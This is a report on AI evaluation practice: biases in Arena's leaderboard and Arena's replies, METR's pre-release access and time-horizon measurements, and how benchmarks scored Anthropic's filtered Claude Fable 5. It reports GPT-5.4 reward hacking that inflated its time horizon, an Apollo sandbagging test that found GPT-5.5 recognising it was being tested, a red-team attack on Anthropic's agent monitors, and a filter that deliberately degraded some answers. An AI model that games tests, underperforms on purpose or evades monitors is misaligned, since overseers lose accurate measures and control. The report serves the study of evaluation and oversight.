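Part of the difference came from how often Arena selected each model. On their busiest days, the most-used models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of battles. The figure was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Arena's founders had published a rule that favours pairs of models whose relative strength is still uncertain, but the researchers saw no evidence that the site used it.

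Past prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close paraphrases count. To estimate how much Arena data could help, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but different shares of that data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as judge and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the opponent. They also tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

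| Arena data in training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against one opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%, while general knowledge did not improve. By the rating formula, that is a gain of about 200 points, ten times the excess from picking the luckiest of 27 variants. A frontier model that has already learned from many similar conversations would probably gain much less, but the experiment suggests that access to prompts could matter more than lucky measurements.

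Arena also stopped testing many models. Its code listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. By their count, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Withdrawing models can distort the ranking because visitors' prompts change over time. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian but was withdrawn early keeps a rating based mostly on other languages. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Removing too many models can also break the chain of battles that makes ratings comparable. The simulations show that these errors are possible, but don't measure how large they were on the real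 leaderboard.

### Arena's replies

In its published response, Arena disputed six of the paper's claims, including the claim that testing variants could raise a rating by 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it would disappear as new votes came in. The table above gives a similar estimate of 14 points, so Arena was right that luck alone has a modest effect. But under Arena's practice at the time, a model tested before release could join the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing". The votes that helped a company choose a variant could therefore also count towards that variant's first public rating. With 27 equally good variants, that rating would be about 15 points too high on average.

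Arena also objected to the experiment with identical copies because the two confidence intervals overlapped. Arena was right that the gap was ordinary noise, but the researchers' argument depends on that noise, since a company that sees both ratings can keep the higher one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* says that large labs received preferential treatment. Arena replied that any company could submit as many private variants as its capacity allowed, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more models. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, counting vision models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The paper counts four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all from the researchers' own experiments, and reports that Cohere had never submitted one before.

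Arena also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, pointing out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company could test several variants. This suggests that the existing rules did not make this clear, and the option is of little use to labs that do not know about it.

Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.8%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). If the two groups do not overlap, they add up to 38.5%, so most of this disagreement is about definitions.

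Finally, Arena objected to the 112% gain on ArenaHard from training on Arena data, noting that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across models does not guarantee that training on Arena prompts would please human voters to the same degree. The 112% should not be read as a gain on Arena itself, though Arena offered no measurement showing that the real gain is small.

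Arena clarified that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. According to its current policy, the rating calculation corrects for unequal sampling. This protects the ratings, but the leading labs still receive extra prompts.

Arena defended pre-release testing as useful to labs and the public, arguing that a "good benchmark should help people find the best model". In explaining its codenamed models, it adds that companies try many variations before a release anyway, and that Arena gives ordinary users a say in the choice. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it makes the leaderboard less reliable for comparing labs, because some have tuned their models to Arena's voters more than others have. ARC Prize, by contrast, refuses to serve as a development tool, and safety evaluators such as METR get early access to find risks, not to help a lab climb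 a ranking.

### Arena's current rules and its customers

Arena has adopted some of the reforms. Under a policy still online in December 2025, it specially marked ratings only if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now apply to every model tested anonymously before release, and the model's rating stays "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count, which determines how quickly the excess disappears.

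Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be available to the general public and stay available for at least 30 days. A lab that wants a rating shortly before the public launch must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it publishes the rating and does not let the company stop the test. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, contains nearly the same rules but also lets companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The newer text omits this option.

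Arena has not accepted the researchers' two most important demands, a strict limit on private variants and permanent publication of every variant's score. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them. Arena still reports the results to them privately and shares the conversations "to help them improve their models". The preliminary label therefore addresses lucky ratings, but companies that test privately still gain an advantage from the practice and the data.

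Labs pay Arena through a commercial service called AI Evaluations, launched in September 2025. In a press release, LMArena (2026) confirmed that labs were among its paying customers. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that used its evaluations to improve their models. The release does not state how much any of them pays. Annualised revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and had more than tripled by June. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, so Arena has to keep winning their business.

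Most of the money Arena has announced came from investors. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, according to LMArena's post on the second round. It raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists no frontier lab among the investors.

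The paid service began five months after the Llama 4 episode, so fees from it cannot explain the unequal testing the researchers found. No evidence has emerged that a paying lab gets a better rating for the same votes. But Arena now earns money by helping labs learn what its voters prefer, and when a lab applies those lessons, the public ranking becomes a weaker guide to how its models perform elsewhere.

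## METR's access to models before release

METR tests unreleased models to find out whether they are dangerous before the public can use them, whereas labs test unreleased models on Arena to choose which version to launch. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, has become a common way to compare labs. METR can measure a public model through the ordinary API, but it needs the lab's consent to test a model before release or to read the model's full reasoning.

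### The length of task a model can complete

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, also gives the stricter 80% horizon. Because horizons measure human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes an expert two hours.

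To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an invented model has a horizon of 4 hours and k is 1. It should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

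In METR's first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR wants to test models early because a warning is most useful while the lab can still delay a launch or add safeguards. The public version is also poorly suited to this kind of test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a public model's safeguards can hide what it can do, and that request limits may leave a tester with too few runs for a reliable result.

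### Access from GPT-4 to Anthropic's offices

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It then seems to have had no special access for about a year, although many people in AI safety assumed it had a standing arrangement with the labs. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, writing that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

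Early access resumed with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024, but only for days. METR had about a week each with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It received the first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the launch, and worked on it for three weeks. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces and attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

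In 2026 METR continued to test models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also began to examine how labs use and control AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot from February 16 to March 16 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about the companies' controls. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

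Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access in September 2026. The company announced in October that a METR team had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Depth, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate access into how deeply a tester can reach into the model, what the lab reveals about it, and how much time the tester has.

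Black-box access lets the tester send prompts and read the output. It can include the reasoning traces and a "helpful-only" version that the lab has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds some internal data, the ability to train the model further on the tester's own examples, and the probability of each possible next word. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. One black-box attempt shows only whether it succeeded, but the probabilities show the 70% directly, without the noise from random sampling. This helps less with long agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of choices. White-box access lets the tester inspect and change all the model's internal calculations. By early 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

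A lab can share information about the model's training data, the released product's settings and tools, internal test results, and safeguards. This information helps testers interpret failures. For example, if the model has standing instructions to avoid a subject, a poor answer may reflect those instructions rather than a lack of ability.

These dimensions can't fully replace one another. A tester with every document but only black-box access may still miss a hidden behaviour, and a tester with deep access needs time to use it.

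The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days of testing "appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, calls the same minimum "often necessary" for substantially new systems. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published testing durations with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. The table converts some of these into weekdays.

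| Model | Tester | Published period | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | September 3–9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | METR | Most work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, first access four weeks before launch | 15–20 |
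| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | April 2–9 | 6 |

METR had access to GPT-5 for 20 days only if it kept that access until the day before launch and every day is counted, including those after it delivered its preliminary results. The other periods on the list are all much shorter. The list leaves out the many tests with no published duration, so the typical period could be longer or shorter. But Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed published reports separately, also found no lab that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Even the lowest of the three access levels they propose requires at least 20 business days.

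Short access periods limit what testers can find. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot build new ones or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

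Unequal access periods also distort comparisons between labs. A tester with three weeks has more time than a tester with one week to find the prompts and tools that suit a model, so the model tested for longer may look more capable for that reason alone. METR can reduce this problem by testing both models again after release.

A longer period can also make the results less accurate, because labs keep changing their models until shortly before launch. A version from 20 business days earlier may differ substantially from the one customers receive.

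### Thirteen hours or six for GPT-5.4

METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, as OpenAI recounts in its guide to outside evaluations.

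At the historical rate of one doubling every seven months, the difference between 6 and 13 hours is nearly eight months of progress. It does not take a huge number of false successes to produce this difference, because the long tasks matter most and any test suite has few of them. If k is 1 in the formula above, lowering the time horizon from 13 to 6 hours reduces the predicted success rate on 13-hour tasks from 50% to 32%, but on one-hour tasks only from 93% to 86%.

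The lower figure may underestimate the model's ability, because it counts every run where the model took a shortcut as a failure, and the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The 13-hour figure, however, includes credit for work the model did not do.

To make this correction, reviewers need to recognise reward hacking. METR's harness records every command an agent runs, whichever lab made the model, so reviewers can see if the agent overwrites the program that times its code. Reward hacking is harder to recognise when an agent guesses what the scoring program checks and writes code that passes those checks but would fail in ordinary use. From the code alone, this can look like an honest mistake, but the reasoning trace may reveal that the agent did it on purpose. OpenAI does not specify how many of GPT-5.4's false successes the reviewers could have identified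 without the traces.

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows that a model's answers alone can make a result look more reassuring than it is. To check whether the model would deliberately underperform, Apollo led it to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. On one test, the model answered every question correctly both with and without this threat. But in 52% of the samples with the threat, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested, compared with none of the samples without the threat.

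Reviewers therefore can't correct a model's time horizon as well when its lab hides the reasoning. They can still remove the obvious cases of cheating, but they will probably miss more of the subtle ones, and each missed case makes the horizon too long. A lab can thus look better in a comparison by hiding the reasoning, even if its model cheats at least as much as others. The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot gave it access to reasoning, so METR could in principle review their models on similar terms. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. The problem is greatest for closed models that METR can reach only through a public API that withholds or summarises the reasoning.

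### Keeping results comparable after a change of tasks

As models improved, METR had too few difficult tasks left to measure them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect.

Either change could have altered the scores of unchanged models, so METR retested earlier models on the new tasks and software and published new estimates. It did not retest models that had been far behind the best at their release, since these were unlikely to affect the trend. METR attributed most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the new software. Within each batch of estimates, it also uses the same scoring, the same curve-fitting method and a small set of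 standard harnesses.

Readers can therefore compare two models' horizons if both come from version 1.1. If one comes from the older version, the gap between them reflects differences in the tests as well as in the models.

The new tasks made the estimates more precise, but the best models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure them well. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence of where it would start to fail. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. Before METR introduced the new tasks, the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had run from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. With as much uncertainty as there is for Claude Opus 4.6, one leading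 model's estimated horizon can be twice another's without establishing which model is better.

### Who pays and who approves the text

METR accepts free tokens from the labs but no money. Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office fund its work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or credits for using its models, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results.

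The publication rules give the lab more direct power. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work a tester produces with them. The definition includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", so results from an early version could stay confidential after the finished model is released. The contract terms are also confidential.

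METR disclosed these conditions in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, writing that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". For the GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given METR assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, which readers cannot check without seeing the removed text. Sato also said that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

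Under the narrower terms of the 2026 pilot, METR gave each company a private report. The company could approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but it had "no editorial control" over the public report. METR can now also disclose whether a company removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers know when important evidence is missing.

Within METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026).

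### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of deep access with little public evidence. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

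METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and other work.

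The assessment still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was.

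METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written of the previous risk report: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it objected that Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample.

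### Letting labs choose their examiner

Anthropic still granted METR wider access after the criticism in May, which is evidence that METR can keep its access without being kind, at least with Anthropic. But METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and a lab that dislikes a report can invite someone else for the next model without cancelling anything.

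*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff for the job and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also disclosed that one member of the November assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

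The argument about authority is the stronger one. METR's published disagreements suggest that personal ties have not kept it from criticising Anthropic, but integrity does not give it the authority to demand a document or delay a launch. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but it depends on Anthropic operationally for models, internal data and desks. METR also wrote that the practices in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

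Because access is voluntary, labs also influence which results exist. A lab can refuse a test, limit it to three days, or choose an evaluator whose methods suit its model. Anthropic itself selected METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The absence of a worrying report may mean that a model is safe, or that nobody had the time or permission to find the problem. Ranking labs by their pre-release reports would therefore favour those that allowed the least scrutiny. Some disputes about who should do the testing would remain even if evaluators were independent of the labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk.

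Labs have practical reasons for limiting access. Details about training could help competitors, and details about safeguards could help attackers. Even the word probabilities that grey-box access provides can reveal parts of a model's design. An evaluator who works with several labs may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time in the busy weeks before a launch. Anthropic reported that its early work with METR required "significant science and engineering support", and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

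Charnock and colleagues think that labs can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of what each visitor opened, secure reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. They consider their middle level, with grey-box access for at least 20 business days, clearly feasible. The concern about trade secrets justifies removing some details from a public report, but it is a much weaker reason for limiting an evaluator to three days, since the same confidentiality agreement could cover a 20-day evaluation.

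## Claude Fable 5, data retention and answers from a second model

METR negotiates its access with each lab separately, but in June 2026 Anthropic set new conditions for every tester at once. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, with filters that block some requests and a rule that Anthropic stores all prompts and outputs for 30 days. The storage rule kept ARC Prize from running its unpublished tasks. Because of the filters, a score published under Fable 5's name could include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days after the release, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and nobody outside the company could repeat the tests for almost three weeks.

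### One trained model, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the release, explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with new filters. Mythos 5 doesn't have these filters and went only to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software. The filters are classifiers, programs that screen each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train another model on Fable 5's answers, and the development of frontier AI.

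Anthropic had evidence that Mythos 5, the unfiltered model, was dangerous. It scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of writing software exploits. In a planning exercise about an engineered crop disease, six teams worked with the model, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) also describes the fear that unrestricted access would make it easier to carry out advanced cyberattacks and develop biological weapons.

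Anthropic has a different reason for the filter on AI development. It worries about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks and may have weaker safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic from competitors, and Anthropic called the original version "competitive use safeguards" in a system card heading.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promised to make the classifiers more precise later. Testers should therefore have expected the classifiers to block many harmless questions.

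### What a blocked request returns

If a classifier flags a question that a developer sends through Anthropic's standard API, the API returns a refusal and a category for the reason. The developer can then resend the question to another model. Developers can also turn on automatic fallback beforehand, so that Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions and the response records the change of model. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, fallback is always on and the user sees a notice.

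Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also switches models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event but not in the answer text, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The switch could also happen in the middle of a long task, with Opus 4.8 continuing what Fable 5 had started.

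For the first two days, the filter on AI development made Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, as another DeepLearning.AI article, *Behold Mythos!*, reported at the time. Testers can count refusals and fallbacks, but they may not be able to tell a deliberately degraded answer from a genuine failure. On June 11 Anthropic announced that this filter now triggered fallback to an Opus model, like the others. It covers a narrow range of requests, such as questions about AI chip design, so it probably affected few benchmark tasks.

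### Thirty days of storage and secret tasks

Many businesses that buy Anthropic's models had negotiated zero data retention. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic ended this for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models of similar ability that it designates. The rule applies on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out.

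Anthropic says it has to keep conversations long enough to analyse them together because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. Espionage campaigns can also be spread over many conversations. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to Forrester, Anthropic has promised not to train new models on the data.

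These reasons are plausible for ordinary customers, but the rule is a problem for testers who must keep their tasks secret. ARC Prize has its own zero-retention rule, so it declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other testers also withheld proprietary prompts.

The extra risk to ARC Prize's puzzles was probably small. Outsiders can hardly check a promise of zero retention, and a tester who trusts Anthropic to delete prompts immediately might equally trust it not to train on them during the following month. But stored tasks can leak through a security breach or a mistake. An exception would also have given Anthropic easier terms than its competitors.

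Epoch AI made the opposite choice and ran FrontierMath. It does not appear to have publicly disclosed the data terms for the Fable 5 scores The Decoder reported. Unless Epoch AI had a private exemption, Anthropic would have stored the problems and Fable 5's answers for 30 days under its published rule. Fable 5 solved almost nine in ten problems, so its answers would have made up most of an answer key. There is no evidence that Anthropic used them. But when a later Claude model does well on the same problems, readers need to know whether Anthropic once held them. Epoch AI could settle this by publishing the terms.

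ARC Prize has since scored all three versions of Fable. Its *Results* lists the following scores, with Claude Opus 5, a July model without the retention rule, for comparison.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 98.5% | 89.2% | none |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | none |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

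ARC Prize cannot have tested Fable 5 on June 9, the day of the model's release, because *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which appeared after the withdrawal, still described ARC Prize as holding back. The table does not give the test date or the data terms. The scores appear to come from ARC Prize's unpublished tasks, since the Opus 5 figures match the Semi-Private scores in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

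The most likely explanation for the change is an exemption. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic now offers some customers zero retention for all three versions of Fable, but only for a limited time and for "their own internal business applications". It is unclear whether a public benchmark fits that description.

Fable 5 and 5.1 still have no official score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unstated rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models, which it attributes to ARC Prize. But the same article says the record before Opus 5 was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 20% was evidently not a verified result and does not belong in a ranking with the other scores.

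### How testers scored the refusals

Testers who did run Fable 5 had to decide how to handle questions it would not answer. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's replies to them as Fable 5's. Vals AI published one set of scores that included such replies and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over.

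| Tester or benchmark | What counts | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | All tasks, with Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9 |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | All questions, with Opus 4.8's answers | 93.18% |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | All questions, refusals as failures | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | All tasks, with Opus 4.8's work | 22.0% |

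Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and ranked it first, about 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of the tasks in the index, most of them science questions. Anthropic had said that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average in ordinary use. Both figures can be right, since benchmarks contain far more graduate-level science than most people's conversations.

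The blended score is fair to a customer who has fallback switched on, but it distorts some comparisons more than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, and fell back on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 answered those questions for both models, so they could add to Fable 5's lead only by chance, and the lead on the other 91% must have been nearer 8 points. In a comparison with GPT-5.5, however, Fable 5 gets credit for questions that Opus 4.8 answered.

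That credit may have put Fable 5 in first place. If Opus 4.8 earned about 60 points out of 100 on the diverted tasks, counting them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by around 0.08 × 60, or about 5 points. That equals its entire lead over GPT-5.5, though the estimate is rough because the index gives different weights to different tests.

On the overall Vals Index, which consists largely of professional work, falling back to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused a question made little difference. Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, removing the fallback moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The lower bound is the 37.6-point difference between the two scores, which comes from Opus 4.8's correct answers. The upper bound is the share of questions counted as failures without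 the fallback. Fable 5 therefore got between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered right.

So 94th place is no evidence that Fable 5 is bad at science. The low score is still useful because it predicts what a developer gets from the API without turning on fallback, and the high score predicts the result with fallback. Neither score measures how well the shared weights would do on all 198 questions with no filter, which readers would need to know to compare Anthropic's research with OpenAI's.

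The filters intervened much more often on some types of task than on others. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on the coding benchmark ProgramBench, so any score reported there for Fable 5 is at least partly Opus 4.8's. Yet Endor Labs, a software-security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. If it ran them in Claude Code, a count of refusals would have missed any requests that went to Opus 4.8, because those appear only in the log.

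### Comparing models on the tasks one of them answered

If the tester leaves out the refused tasks, every remaining answer comes from Fable 5, but the comparison is fair only if the same tasks are left out for every other model. Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, take a test of 100 questions, 20 of them on biology. Alder refuses the biology questions and solves 60 of the other 80. Birch solves 62 of those 80 and 8 of the 20 on biology. If the tester leaves out the biology questions only for Alder, Alder scores 75% and Birch 70%, even though Birch solved more of the 80 other questions.

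| | Other questions (80) | Biology (20) | Score on all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | refused | 75% |
| Birch | 62 | 8 | 70% |

Alder appears to lead by 5 points because the tester left the biology questions, where Birch scored lowest, out of Alder's score. On the 80 questions that both models answered, Birch leads by 77.5% to 75%. If the biology questions had been easy, the error would have favoured Birch.

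*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems to have avoided this mistake. It describes 1,490 tasks that professionals had already done in their own work, such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another. An agent works on a virtual machine with the usual software, and a program compares its files with an expert's. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex.

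On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all tasks, Fable 5 with fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. GPT-5.5's score differs slightly between the two comparisons, which suggests that the evaluators scored it on the same subset of tasks as Fable 5 in the first.

The reported share of diverted tasks does not fit these scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives about 35%, along with a pass rate of 17.6% on the diverted tasks. If w is the diverted share, the overall pass rate should be

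22.8 × (1 − w) + 17.6 × w = 22.0

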